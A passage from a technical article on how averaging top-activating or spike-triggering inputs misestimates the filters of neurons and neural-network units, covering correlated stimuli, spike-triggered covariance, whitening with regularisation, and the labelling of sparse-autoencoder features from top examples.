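| Top 10% | 1.57 | 0.78 | 53° |
| Top 1% | 2.38 | 1.19 | 53° |
| Top 0.1% | 3.01 | 1.51 | 53° |

The last row shows the top 25 inputs from a set of 25,000. The inhibitory pixel is 1.51 standard deviations above its mean, so the false excitation looks stronger than with a looser cutoff.

A strict cut also makes the average noisier. Going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% roughly doubles the length of the average but leaves a hundredth as many examples, which makes the random error in each pixel ten times larger. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls to about a fifth of its previous value. For estimating a direction from Gaussian inputs, the best cut keeps about 27% of the dataset.

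Actuaries use the same mathematics to estimate the average loss in years when losses exceed some threshold. Landsman and Valdez (2003) derive explicit formulas for this average in *Tail Conditional Expectations for Elliptical Distributions*. If $x$ lists the losses in several lines of business and $u$ is the total, then $T$ gives the average loss in each line during those years. A line can have large losses in those years because its losses are positively correlated with those of the other lines, even if its own share of the total is small.

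### What the average adds to a latent's pattern

The generative pattern is a different target, and the average misses it for a different reason. With inputs again built as $x = \sum_j s_j\varphi_j$ plus noise, take all those in which latent $i$ has the value $a$. If the noise averages to zero whatever the latents do, the mean of these inputs, less the overall mean, is

$$E[x \mid s_i = a] - \bar{x} = (a - \bar{s}_i)\,\varphi_i + \sum_{j \neq i}\big(E[s_j \mid s_i = a] - \bar{s}_j\big)\,\varphi_j.$$

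The first term is the latent's own pattern. The sum, called the co-activation term, adds every other latent's pattern, weighted by how much more active than usual that latent is when latent $i$ has the value $a$. The co-activation term doesn't depend on how well anything detects latent $i$, so it would appear in the average even if we knew the true value of every latent.

Suppose two latents have the patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. When the first latent is 2, the second averages $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, so the average input is $(2, 1.2)$. The second pixel averages 60% of the first pixel's value, even though the first latent adds nothing to the second pixel.

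The formula doesn't require Gaussian latents. Suppose each latent is either on (1) or off (0), and each is on in 10% of inputs. If latent 2 is on in 70% of the inputs that contain latent 1, its pattern enters the average for latent 1 with a weight of 0.6. If latent 3 never occurs with latent 1, its pattern has a weight of −0.1, so the average contains a faint negative copy of a pattern that is absent from all the averaged inputs. Weak co-activation can also add up. If thirty latents have a weight of 0.05 each and their patterns all include the same frequency channel at full strength, together they contribute 1.5 to that channel, more than latent 1's own pattern can.

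When the latents are independent, fixing $s_i$ leaves the mean of every other latent $s_j$ at $\bar{s}_j$. Subtracting the overall mean therefore removes the other latents' contribution and leaves a scaled copy of $\varphi_i$. The same holds for the average of the top-activating inputs at any threshold on $s_i$, because the other latents have the same expected contribution to every input above the threshold.

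Independent latents can still produce correlated inputs, since one pattern may cover several pixels. The two-pixel latents from the discussion of sparse coding are a good case. Latent 1 has the pattern $(1, 0)$, latent 2 has the pattern $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the filter that recovers latent 1 is $(1, -0.75)$. If the latents are independent with a variance of 1 and there is no noise,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

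The average over these inputs matches the generative pattern exactly but points 37 degrees away from the filter. To find what the latent adds to an image, it is therefore better to average natural inputs than white noise, as long as the latents are independent.

The two kinds of distortion are connected. Suppose a linear unit with the filter $w_i$ recovers latent $i$ exactly. Then $Cw_i$ lists the covariance of each pixel with $s_i$, and since the pixels are sums of patterns,

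$$Cw_i = \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(s_j, s_i)\,\varphi_j.$$

Multiplying both sides of Haufe and colleagues' formula for converting filters to patterns by the covariance of the signals gives the same equation. If the two latents have a correlation of 0.6 instead of zero, the right-hand side is $(1, 0) + 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48)$. The second pixel is then negative in the filter, zero in the pattern and positive in the average.

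But a different unit produces the same average. Suppose the latents are independent again and the filter is $(1, 0)$, which doesn't cancel latent 2 and so picks up 0.6 of its activity. With the matrix $C$ above, $Cw$ is again $(1.36, 0.48)$. From the average alone, we can't tell a selective unit whose latent often occurs with another from an unselective unit that responds to two independent latents.

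### Which inputs obey these rules

The co-activation formula follows from the definition of a mean, so it needs no symmetry in the inputs. The $Cw$ rule does, although it needs less than a Gaussian distribution. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, derive it for any elliptical distribution, meaning one that a linear stretching of the axes turns into a spherical one. Write $x = Sz$, where $z$ is spherically symmetric with a variance of 1 in every direction and $S$ does the stretching, so that $C = SS^{\top}$. The unit's weighted sum is

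$$w \cdot Sz = (S^{\top}w) \cdot z,$$

so in the unstretched space its filter is $S^{\top}w$. By the mirror-image argument, the average of $z$ points along $S^{\top}w$. Stretching it back gives $SS^{\top}w = Cw$. The two factors of $S$ arise because filters and inputs transform differently. Multiplying the average by the inverse of $C$ would undo both.

Statisticians use a slightly weaker requirement, the linearity condition. Among inputs that share the same value of $w \cdot x$, the mean of $x$ has to be a linear function of that value. This is enough for the regression argument, because $e$ then averages to zero at every value of $u$ even if it isn't independent of $u$. Elliptical inputs meet the condition because, as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) shows, their distributions remain elliptical after linear transformations and after conditioning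 on some of the variables. For a unit with several filters, a 1991 theorem by Ker-Chau Li, restated in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018), shows that the average is a mixture of $Cw_1, \dots, Cw_K$.

There is some reason to expect the condition to hold roughly for inputs with many dimensions. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) cites work from 1984 showing that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to Gaussian. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, adds that for most directions the spread around the linear mean is also nearly constant. These results may not apply to a trained unit's filter, because it is not a random direction. Sparse coding, for example, looks for the directions in which natural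 data are least Gaussian, and these are probably the exceptions.

Conversely, Paninski (2003) proved in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* that if the input distribution is not elliptically symmetric, the average departs from $Cw$ for some nonlinearity, however many spikes are collected. He notes that natural signals usually lack this symmetry. For photographs and recordings, $Cw$ is therefore only an approximation to the average, and skewed inputs add further errors.

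Not every unit has the problem that Paninski's result describes. For a half-rectified unit, which sets negative sums to zero and passes on positive ones, the response-weighted average is proportional to $Cw$ whenever each input is as common as its negative. This is because inputs with positive sums then contribute half of $E[ux]$, which is $Cw$ by definition. This guarantee doesn't extend to the top-activating average, because picking the highest responses is itself a sharp nonlinearity.

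The response-weighted and top-activating averages can differ even in a tiny dataset. Suppose each input lights or darkens one of two pixels, giving $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, all equally common. The pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, so $Cw$ points along $w$. For a half-rectified unit with $w = (1, 0.9)$, the response-weighted average is correctly proportional to $(1, 0.9)$. But the top quarter of the inputs are all $(1, 0)$, so the top-activating average omits the second pixel entirely. With the top half, it becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. In this dataset, a stricter cut therefore moves the average further from the direction of $w$. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a similar stimulus with ten inputs and a unit whose response levels off, and the spike-triggered average leaned strongly towards one axis.

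Even with perfectly symmetric inputs, the average can vanish for a unit that has a filter. Its length is proportional to $E[uf(u)]$, which is zero if the unit responds equally to $u$ and $-u$, as a unit that squares its input does. The standard example is the complex cell of visual cortex, which responds to an edge whichever side is brighter. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an ideal complex cell's response to 50,000 white-noise stimuli. The cell fired 4,298 spikes, and the spike-triggered average had no visible structure.

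### Why more data does not help

Paninski writes the expected error of an estimate from $N$ samples as

$$\text{error} \approx \alpha N^{-\gamma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 1/2 and the error is the angle between the estimated and the true filter. More data reduces the first term. The second, $\beta$, is what would remain with infinite data.

For white Gaussian noise, $\beta$ is zero as long as the average doesn't vanish, but the first term can be large. If $N$ is the number of spikes, $\alpha$ grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and shrinks as the spike-triggering inputs move further from the mean along the filter. For a filter of 4,225 numbers and a neuron that fires whenever its weighted sum is positive, Paninski's formula implies that getting within 10 degrees of the true filter takes about 218,000 spikes. For a cell whose response is almost symmetric, the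 spike-triggering inputs barely shift, so the average converges but may need more spikes than anyone can record.

With the two correlated pixels, $\beta$ is 53 degrees. The average of ten inputs might by luck be closer to $w$ than that, but the average of ten million will be almost exactly $Cw$. More data doesn't remove the co-activation term either. In the example with the average $(2, 1.2)$, a larger dataset brings the second number closer to 1.2, even though the latent itself contributes nothing to that pixel.

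The bootstrap, the usual check on reliability, doesn't detect the problem either. The experimenter draws many random samples from the recorded data, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. Schwartz and colleagues use this to measure the accuracy of filters and note that it assumes no systematic bias, since it compares each estimate with the mean of the estimates rather than with the true filter. For the two-pixel unit, a long recording would give narrow error bars around a positive value for the pixel that inhibits the unit.

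## Averaging unlike inputs and looking only at extreme examples

Even when the inputs are uncorrelated, an average can mislead if a unit responds to several inputs that look nothing alike. Looking at the strongest examples one at a time avoids this problem, but those examples can differ from the weaker examples that make up most of the unit's activity.

### When the average cancels

For a unit that squares its weighted sum, inputs resembling $w$ and $-w$ cancel in the spike-triggered average. Averaging the top-activating inputs is no better, because the top 25 would rarely split evenly between the two kinds. Their average would usually contain a copy of $w$ or $-w$ at about 16% of full strength, and a second sample could easily give the opposite pattern.

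Spike-triggered covariance recovers the direction by measuring how widely the spike-triggering stimuli spread, rather than where their mean lies. If $m$ is the mean of the stimuli that preceded $N$ spikes, the matrix is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x(t_n)-m\big)\big(x(t_n)-m\big)^{\top}.$$

White noise with a variance of 1 has that same variance in every direction. If the stimuli before spikes have a variance clearly above or below 1 along some direction, that direction affects the neuron. The eigenvectors of $\hat{C}$ with the largest and smallest variances give these directions.

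For the squaring unit, scale $w$ to a length of 1, write $u = w \cdot x$, and let $v$ be the stimulus's value along any direction at right angles to $w$. Each stimulus counts in proportion to $u^2$, so with Gaussian noise the two variances are

$$\frac{E[u^2 \cdot u^2]}{E[u^2]} = 3 \quad\text{along } w, \qquad \frac{E[u^2 \cdot v^2]}{E[u^2]} = 1 \quad\text{along } v.$$

The direction with the largest variance is therefore $w$, or equivalently $-w$ for this unit. If large sums of either sign suppress a unit, the variance along $w$ instead falls below 1, for example to 0.5 when the response is $e^{-u^2/2}$.

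Describing what a complex cell in visual cortex responds to usually takes two directions in input space. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports that covariance analysis found two in 17 of 26 complex cells in cats. Each resembled a small patch of stripes that fades at the edges, and the two sets of stripes were offset by about a quarter of a cycle. If a cell uses two such patches as filters, squares their outputs and adds them, its response stays the same wherever the stripes in an image fall, because $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$.

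Ahn, Rueckauer and colleagues (2020), in *New Features of Receptive Fields in Mouse Retina through Spike-triggered Covariance*, compared the two methods on the same cells. They showed pieces of mouse retina a random black-and-white checkerboard that changed ten times a second for 15 minutes. Of 483 ganglion cells, 358 responded to light, and in 150 of those (42%) covariance revealed at least one significant direction beyond the average. The benefit was clearest for ON/OFF cells, which fire both when a light comes on and when it goes off. Their averages had only weak peaks, but covariance revealed a brief pattern with a positive and a negative phase. The stimuli that triggered spikes varied more than usual along this pattern, and no other cell type had this pattern with raised variance.

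Every cell with a significant direction in its covariance also had a nonzero average, so complete cancellation may be rare in the retina. Real ON/OFF cells probably respond slightly more to either light or dark, so their averages are weak rather than zero.

Ahn and colleagues also found many directions with reduced variance, which they suggest could reflect inhibition. These directions are less certain because the original method is guaranteed to work only with Gaussian stimuli, as Samengo and Gollisch note, and each square of this checkerboard was either 1 or −1. The variance of such a square is 1 minus its squared mean. If a square averages 0.5 before spikes, its variance drops to 0.75, even for a cell with a single filter and no inhibition.

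Estimating a covariance matrix also takes much more data than estimating an average. Ahn and colleagues limited their analysis to nine squares and ten time steps, so their average has 90 numbers, but the matrix has 4,095 distinct numbers. Młynarski and McDermott's sound patterns have 4,225 numbers each, so the matrix would have about 8.9 million distinct numbers.

### Searching for unlike images

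A few directions cannot describe a unit in a deep network that responds to, say, a dark grid at any position and angle. In 2018, Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, searched for whole sets of images instead. They started from $n$ images of random noise and changed the pixels step by step to increase

$$\sum_{i} y_i + \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

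Here $y_i$ is the unit's activation for image $i$, $P$ is a model of natural images that favours realistic results, and $d$ is the difference between the activity that two images produce in the preceding layer. Because the last term uses the smallest distance in the set, every image has to differ from every other. If it used the average distance, half the images could show one pattern and half its opposite, with nothing in between.

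The first test of the search used a simulated complex cell that responded to stripes in any position with at least 80% of its maximum response, but slightly more strongly to stripes in one position. Without the distance term, four of six images converged on that position, so the cell looked like a simple cell. With a suitable $\lambda$, the images spread evenly over all positions.

They then tested VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, raising $\lambda$ for each unit as far as they could while keeping the mean activation above 90% of the maximum. In one layer of 256 units, this at least doubled the smallest distance between images and in some cases increased it a hundredfold. The increase was much smaller when the same network had random weights, so the tolerance came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid wherever its lines fell, so averaging its images would blur the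 grid away. Another responded to a circular shape in a fixed place but in many sizes and colours.

The 90% threshold was chosen by eye, and a lower one would admit a wider distribution of images. The search also shows only what the network does, so when the network models a brain, an image that excites a model neuron may not excite the real one. To check this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers recorded thousands of neurons while mice viewed 5,100 natural images, then trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to synthesise new images and showed them to the mice while recording the same neurons. A related analysis found that neurons tolerated more variation than the neurons that send them signals.

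### How much the strongest inputs matter

A set of images that all excite a unit to 90% of its maximum leaves out what the unit does at 20%. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters. They took ResNet-50, another network that classifies photographs, set one channel at a time to zero, and recorded the effect on each of the 50,000 images in a standard test set. A channel's impact on an image is

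$$I = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc} - \Delta L}{2}.$$

$\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the channel's contribution to getting that image right, as a fraction of all correct answers. $\Delta L$ is its contribution to the loss, the network's error score, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means the channel helps. The strongest inputs' share of the impact is the sum of the absolute impacts over the images that activate the channel most, divided by the same sum over all images. The averages for all channels are as follows.

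| Most activating images | Fraction of images | Share of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

The first two rows correspond to common practice. MILAN, which writes descriptions of units automatically, uses the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, a similar method, uses the top 100. Both leave out more than 98% of a typical channel's impact. But each of the top 15 images matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, so a researcher who can look at only 15 has some reason to choose these.

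The measure probably understates the importance of strong inputs. Zero can be an unusual value for a channel, so setting the channel to zero may disturb the network even on images unrelated to what it detects. The measure also ignores the signs of the changes, so many small, irrelevant ones add up instead of cancelling.

Still, a channel's weaker activations can have different causes from its strong ones. One channel in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower levels it responds to dog-like animals, which someone looking only at its top 15 images would miss. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. For example, a description can have a large weight on "snowmobile" and a smaller one on "ski".

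### Testing explanations on all inputs

People usually check a description of a unit by asking raters whether it fits the most activating inputs, the same kind of inputs they used to write it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds to pets. The unit responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit the three pictures it responds to, so both get a perfect score. Only the other three pictures show that "animal" is wrong, and the raters never see them.

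A fairer test is the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept over all images. But asking three people to label 50,000 images costs about $600 for one description of one unit. A small random sample would often miss the concept, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 90 images has only a 9% chance of including it.

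Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used importance sampling. They chose images that were likely to affect the correlation, mostly those that activated the unit strongly and that an automatic image-labelling model rated likely to contain the concept. They then weighted each image to correct for its higher chance of selection, so the estimate still described all the inputs. This reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. A better way of combining the raters' answers cut the number of labels needed by another factor of five, and the cost of judging 1,000 descriptions fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

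Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 200 units from two image networks. Oikarinen and Weng's method, limited to one concept per unit, did best, with a mean correlation of 0.19. The other four scored between 0.12 and 0.16, including two that use large language models to write detailed descriptions from strongly activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Oikarinen and Weng's method did best because it is the only one that fits the whole range of activations. This is plausible, but the method's inventors also ran the comparison, and the test measures something close to fit across all activations. Even the best descriptions were poor, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activity.

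### Labels for language-model features

Sparse autoencoders can have a million features or more, so researchers ask a language model to label them from examples that activate them, often only a few extreme ones. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), the labelling model received eight top-activating texts per feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues drew the activating examples at random several times and found that scores depended heavily on which examples they drew. One common score measures how well a second model can predict a feature's activations from its label. For the small model Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in this score, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

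Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested whether labels based on top examples also hold for weaker activations. For each of more than 500 features, they gave a language model 40 examples, taken either from the top or from the whole range of activations, and asked for a label. A second model then used the label to judge which of 200 texts activate the feature. Half of them did, including ten from each tenth of the feature's range.

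Labels written from top examples were more specific and better at excluding texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activate it weakly. Labels written from the whole range of examples missed fewer of these texts, but some were too broad to mean much. If the test had used only top examples, as many tests do, it would not have revealed the difference on weakly activating texts.

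Sometimes the label is accurate but the feature fails to activate when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly in a sample of two million tokens. They then asked a language model to write ten new texts like these. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these new texts that activate it.

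They applied the test to an autoencoder with a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that looked clearly interpretable from their examples, most activated on more than half of the new texts, but 82 activated on half or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. The raters judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts. A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests may therefore fail to activate on many other harmful requests.

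The problem is worse in larger autoencoders. Mean sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These figures are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features sampled from the largest autoencoders. Most of the new texts were also modelled on top examples, so the test provides little evidence about texts that activate a feature weakly.

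### The case for top examples

Top examples have advantages. They are real inputs, a single pass through a dataset finds them for every unit, and people usually find them easier to interpret than inputs that activate a unit weakly. Oikarinen and colleagues concede that their criticism may apply less to sparse autoencoders, whose features more often stand for one thing.

Real examples can also be more useful than generated ones. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that activate a chosen feature. Eight attempts were enough to activate 89% of 512 features, and for about 30% of the features the best generated text produced a stronger activation than any text in a corpus of ten million tokens. But labels based on the generated texts covered only 38% of other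 texts that activate the feature, compared with 71% for labels based on 16 top examples from the corpus.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety, since the generated texts for a feature tend to resemble one another. Choosing the most varied texts did not close the gap, so a lack of variety may be only part of the reason. Even the labels based on real top examples missed 29% of the activating texts.

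A real example can also mislead when a tool shows only part of it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a viewer that by default shows short excerpts around a feature's strongest activations. In a trial with five doctoral students, copying an excerpt into the viewer's test box didn't always reproduce the activation, because the activation can depend on words outside the excerpt.

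A labeller who sees inputs that activate a unit weakly as well as strongly doesn't have to rely on the extremes. Paulo and colleagues sample from different levels of activation, a practice they take from Bricken and colleagues. With such a sample, a labeller might notice that the channel that responds to snow also responds to dogs.

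## Correcting the average with better stimuli or better statistics

For Gaussian inputs, the average points along $Cw$ instead of the filter $w$. An experimenter can avoid this by using uncorrelated stimuli, or correct for it by dividing $C$ out of the average afterwards. Natural inputs are not Gaussian, so they need other corrections, which assume less about the inputs but require more data or a long search.

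### Stimuli without correlations

For white noise, the covariance matrix is $C = s^2 I$, where $s^2$ is the variance of each value and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. So $Cw = s^2 w$, and the average needs no correction.

This works well in the retina. Chichilnisky showed macaque retinas a flickering display in which the red, green and blue light at each location varied independently. The average for one ganglion cell showed a bright patch with a faint dark ring around it. The pattern was absent earlier than about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so the cell's response depends on roughly the last 200 milliseconds of light. Chichilnisky then estimated the nonlinearity by computing the weighted sum at every moment, grouping moments with similar sums, and taking the mean spike count in each group. The linear-nonlinear models in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity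 in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* also take their filters from white-noise averages, even when the goal is to predict responses to natural movies.

The main drawback of white noise is that it barely excites many units. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013), in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, examined patches of 16 by 16 pixels from natural photographs. One direction, roughly the brightness of the whole patch, had about 100 times the variance of an average direction. Suppose a unit measures this brightness as a weighted sum of the pixels, scaled so that white noise gives the sum a standard deviation of 1, and fires when the sum exceeds 4. Photographs with the same variance per pixel give the sum a standard deviation of about 10. If both sums are Gaussian, the unit fires for about a third of the photographs but for only one noise frame in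 32,000. At 75 frames a second, that is one spike every seven minutes. Raising the contrast of the noise helps, but only until its pixels reach black and white.

White noise works better than photographs for fine detail because it contains more of it. But Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, name several regions further from the senses where noise works less well than natural stimuli, including the visual areas V2 and V4 and the auditory cortex beyond its primary area.

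A compromise is Gaussian noise with the same covariance as natural images, similar to the noise that Aljadeff and colleagues showed to salamander retinas. It looks like clouds, with large light and dark patches that would drive the brightness unit about as well as photographs do. The average is still exactly proportional to $Cw$. However, the noise has no sharp edges or corners, so a unit that needs an arc would still rarely respond.

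### Dividing out the covariance

If the average $A$ is proportional to $Cw$, multiplying it by the inverse of $C$ recovers the direction of the filter:

$$C^{-1}A \;\propto\; C^{-1}Cw = w.$$

This is whitening. For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.8, the average was proportional to $(0.6, 0.3)$, and

$$C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

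The second pixel, which seemed to excite the unit, now has its correct negative weight.

One can also remove the correlations from the stimuli first, average the transformed stimuli, and convert the result back. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) describes both versions, which give the same filter.

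Theunissen and colleagues divide the average's component along each eigenvector of $C$ by the corresponding eigenvalue. When the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors are sine waves, so whitening means dividing the Fourier transform of the average by the power spectrum of the stimuli. Natural sounds roughly meet this condition in time but not across frequency channels, so Theunissen and colleagues take the Fourier transform over time only, then invert a separate matrix of channel covariances for each temporal frequency. For a pattern with 65 channels and 65 time steps, this replaces one matrix of 4,225 rows with 65 matrices of 65 rows each.

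Computing the whitened average is the same as linear regression. Whatever the inputs, it gives the weights that best predict the unit's response on that dataset as a weighted sum of the input values. Whether those weights match the unit's own filter depends on the inputs and the nonlinearity.

### Noise and regularisation

Whitening also amplifies noise. In the two-pixel example, $C$ has an eigenvalue of 1.8 for brightness, the direction $(1, 1)$, and 0.2 for contrast, the direction $(1, -1)$. The average splits into $0.45\,(1, 1) + 0.15\,(1, -1)$, and dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives

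$$\frac{0.45}{1.8}\,(1, 1) + \frac{0.15}{0.2}\,(1, -1) = 0.25\,(1, 1) + 0.75\,(1, -1) = (1, -0.5).$$

If the contrast part of the average is too large by 0.05, the division turns this into an error of 0.25, and the estimate becomes $(1.25, -0.75)$. An error of the same size in the brightness part shrinks to about 0.03.

In practice the difference is smaller, because the average fluctuates less along directions in which the stimuli vary less. With $N$ spikes, its error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$. Dividing by $\lambda$ leaves an error of $1/\sqrt{\lambda N}$, so the contrast part of the filter has three times the error of the brightness part, rather than nine times.

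The eigenvalues of natural stimuli are much more uneven. Lesica and colleagues note that the largest and smallest can differ by several orders of magnitude. If the ratio is 10,000, the error is a hundred times larger in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue than in the direction with the largest, and the estimated filter can then consist mostly of noise. No calculation can avoid this entirely, because few of the inputs test the unit in the directions with small eigenvalues.

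The experimenter usually has to estimate $C$ from a limited sample too, so whitening can't be exact. Aljadeff and colleagues examined the effect of limited data on spike-triggered covariance, which looks for directions in which the stimuli before spikes have an unusual variance. They simulated a one-filter neuron, using 1,189 stimuli and 329 spikes. A variance estimated from 329 stimuli is typically off by about 8%. Along the dominant direction, brightness, which has about 100 times the average variance, that error is about eight times the variance of an average direction. The method found no significant direction, although the spikes contained enough information to identify the filter. Testing only the directions at right angles to the dominant one made the method at least ten times more sensitive.

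Regularisation reduces the noise by correcting less in the directions with small eigenvalues. Theunissen and colleagues dropped every direction whose eigenvalue fell below a threshold. Lesica and colleagues kept just enough directions to account for a chosen share of the variance. A gentler method adds a constant to every eigenvalue before dividing. Willmore and Smyth's *Methods for first-order kernel estimation* compares several such corrections, with and without regularisation, on simulated simple cells.

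For the two pixels, dropping the contrast direction leaves $0.25\,(1, 1)$, so the inhibitory pixel seems excitatory again. Adding 0.2 to both eigenvalues gives

$$\frac{0.45}{2.0}\,(1, 1) + \frac{0.15}{0.4}\,(1, -1) = (0.6, -0.15).$$

The second weight now has the right sign, but its size relative to the first is only half what it should be. As the constant grows, the estimate turns back towards the uncorrected average. Regularisation therefore reintroduces some of the original distortion, mostly in the fine detail, where natural stimuli vary least. Regularisation can still be worthwhile. In one simulation by Lesica and colleagues with 576-pixel images, the best estimate used only 75 of the 576 directions.

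In a 2003 experiment, researchers flashed photographs of natural scenes at anaesthetised ferrets while recording from simple cells in the visual cortex. They tested whether each cell's map predicted which striped grating the cell preferred, which they measured independently. The raw average predicted the preferred orientation of the stripes well, with a correlation of 0.91 across cells, but not the preferred spatial frequency, which is how fine the stripes are. A regularised inverse gave sharper maps from a fairly small number of photographs, and these maps predicted orientation with a correlation of 0.96 and spatial frequency with one of 0.89.

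The shape of $C$ probably explains why the raw average got the cell's preferred orientation right but its preferred spatial frequency wrong. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so multiplying by $C$ boosts stripes of one cycle per degree 16 times as much as stripes of four cycles per degree. If a cell weights the finer stripes four times as strongly as the coarser ones, the coarser ones will be four times as strong in its average. Power depends much less on orientation, so the average still shows the preferred orientation.

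The ferret maps did less well as complete models. When the researchers used them to predict responses to the photographs, they found that the cells' output grew faster than the weighted sum and that there were nonlinear influences from outside the mapped field.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Such nonlinearities matter because whitening handles them correctly only for certain inputs. To see why, split the response into a straight-line fit and a remainder, $f(u) = a + bu + g(u)$, where $g(u)$ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the weighted sum $u$. For inputs with a mean of zero,

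$$C^{-1}E[f(u)\,x] = b\,w + C^{-1}E[g(u)\,x].$$

The first term is the filter for any input distribution. For Gaussian inputs, the second term is zero, because the mean of $x$ at each value of $u$ is proportional to $u$, and $g(u)$ is uncorrelated with $u$. For other inputs, the mean of $x$ can vary nonlinearly with $u$, and the curved part of the response can then correlate with that mean. The error therefore occurs only when the unit is nonlinear and the inputs lack the symmetry of a Gaussian.

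Lesica and colleagues show that skewed inputs can cause this error even without correlations. In their example, each value comes independently from an exponential distribution, so most values are slightly below the mean and a few are far above it. The simulated unit weights the values by the filter $(0.3, -0.15)$, which has the same direction as $(1, -0.5)$. It then passes on positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. If each value has a variance of 1, the response-weighted average for a filter of $(1, -0.5)$ works out to $(1.83, -0.33)$, which is proportional to $(1, -0.18)$. Whitening doesn't change this average, because $C$ is already the identity matrix.

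The inhibitory weight comes out too small because the second pixel can never be more than one standard deviation below its mean. A dark second pixel can add at most 0.5 to the sum, while a bright first pixel can add any amount. The inputs that excite the unit most therefore have a very bright first pixel and provide little information about the second.

The error can be severe with photographs. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a simple cell that responded to patches of 30 by 30 pixels and fired when a weighted sum of the pixels, plus some noise, passed a threshold. To rule out sampling error, they weighted each patch by the model's exact firing rate, equivalent to recording for an unlimited time. After whitening, the estimated filter had a projection of only about 0.14 on the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The angle between them was about 82 degrees. Smoothing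 the average would not have been justified either, because it contained no noise.

They confirmed the cause by changing one condition at a time. Whitening recovered the filter when the stimuli were Gaussian with the same covariance as the photographs. It also recovered the filter when the noise was about six times the standard deviation of the weighted sum, because the noise blurs the threshold until the mean response is almost a straight line. But in a real recording, that much noise would make the whitened average unusable.

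The figure of 0.14 may overstate the practical damage. In the formula for the error, $C^{-1}$ multiplies the unwanted term, so the error grows most along directions in which photographs hardly vary. Such errors distort the estimated filter but have less effect on predicted responses to other photographs. Lesica and colleagues also cite earlier simulations with natural stimuli in which the whitened estimate came out close to the true filter. They conclude that the size of the error depends on the stimuli, and that researchers should check it in each new experiment.

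### Reweighting skewed stimuli

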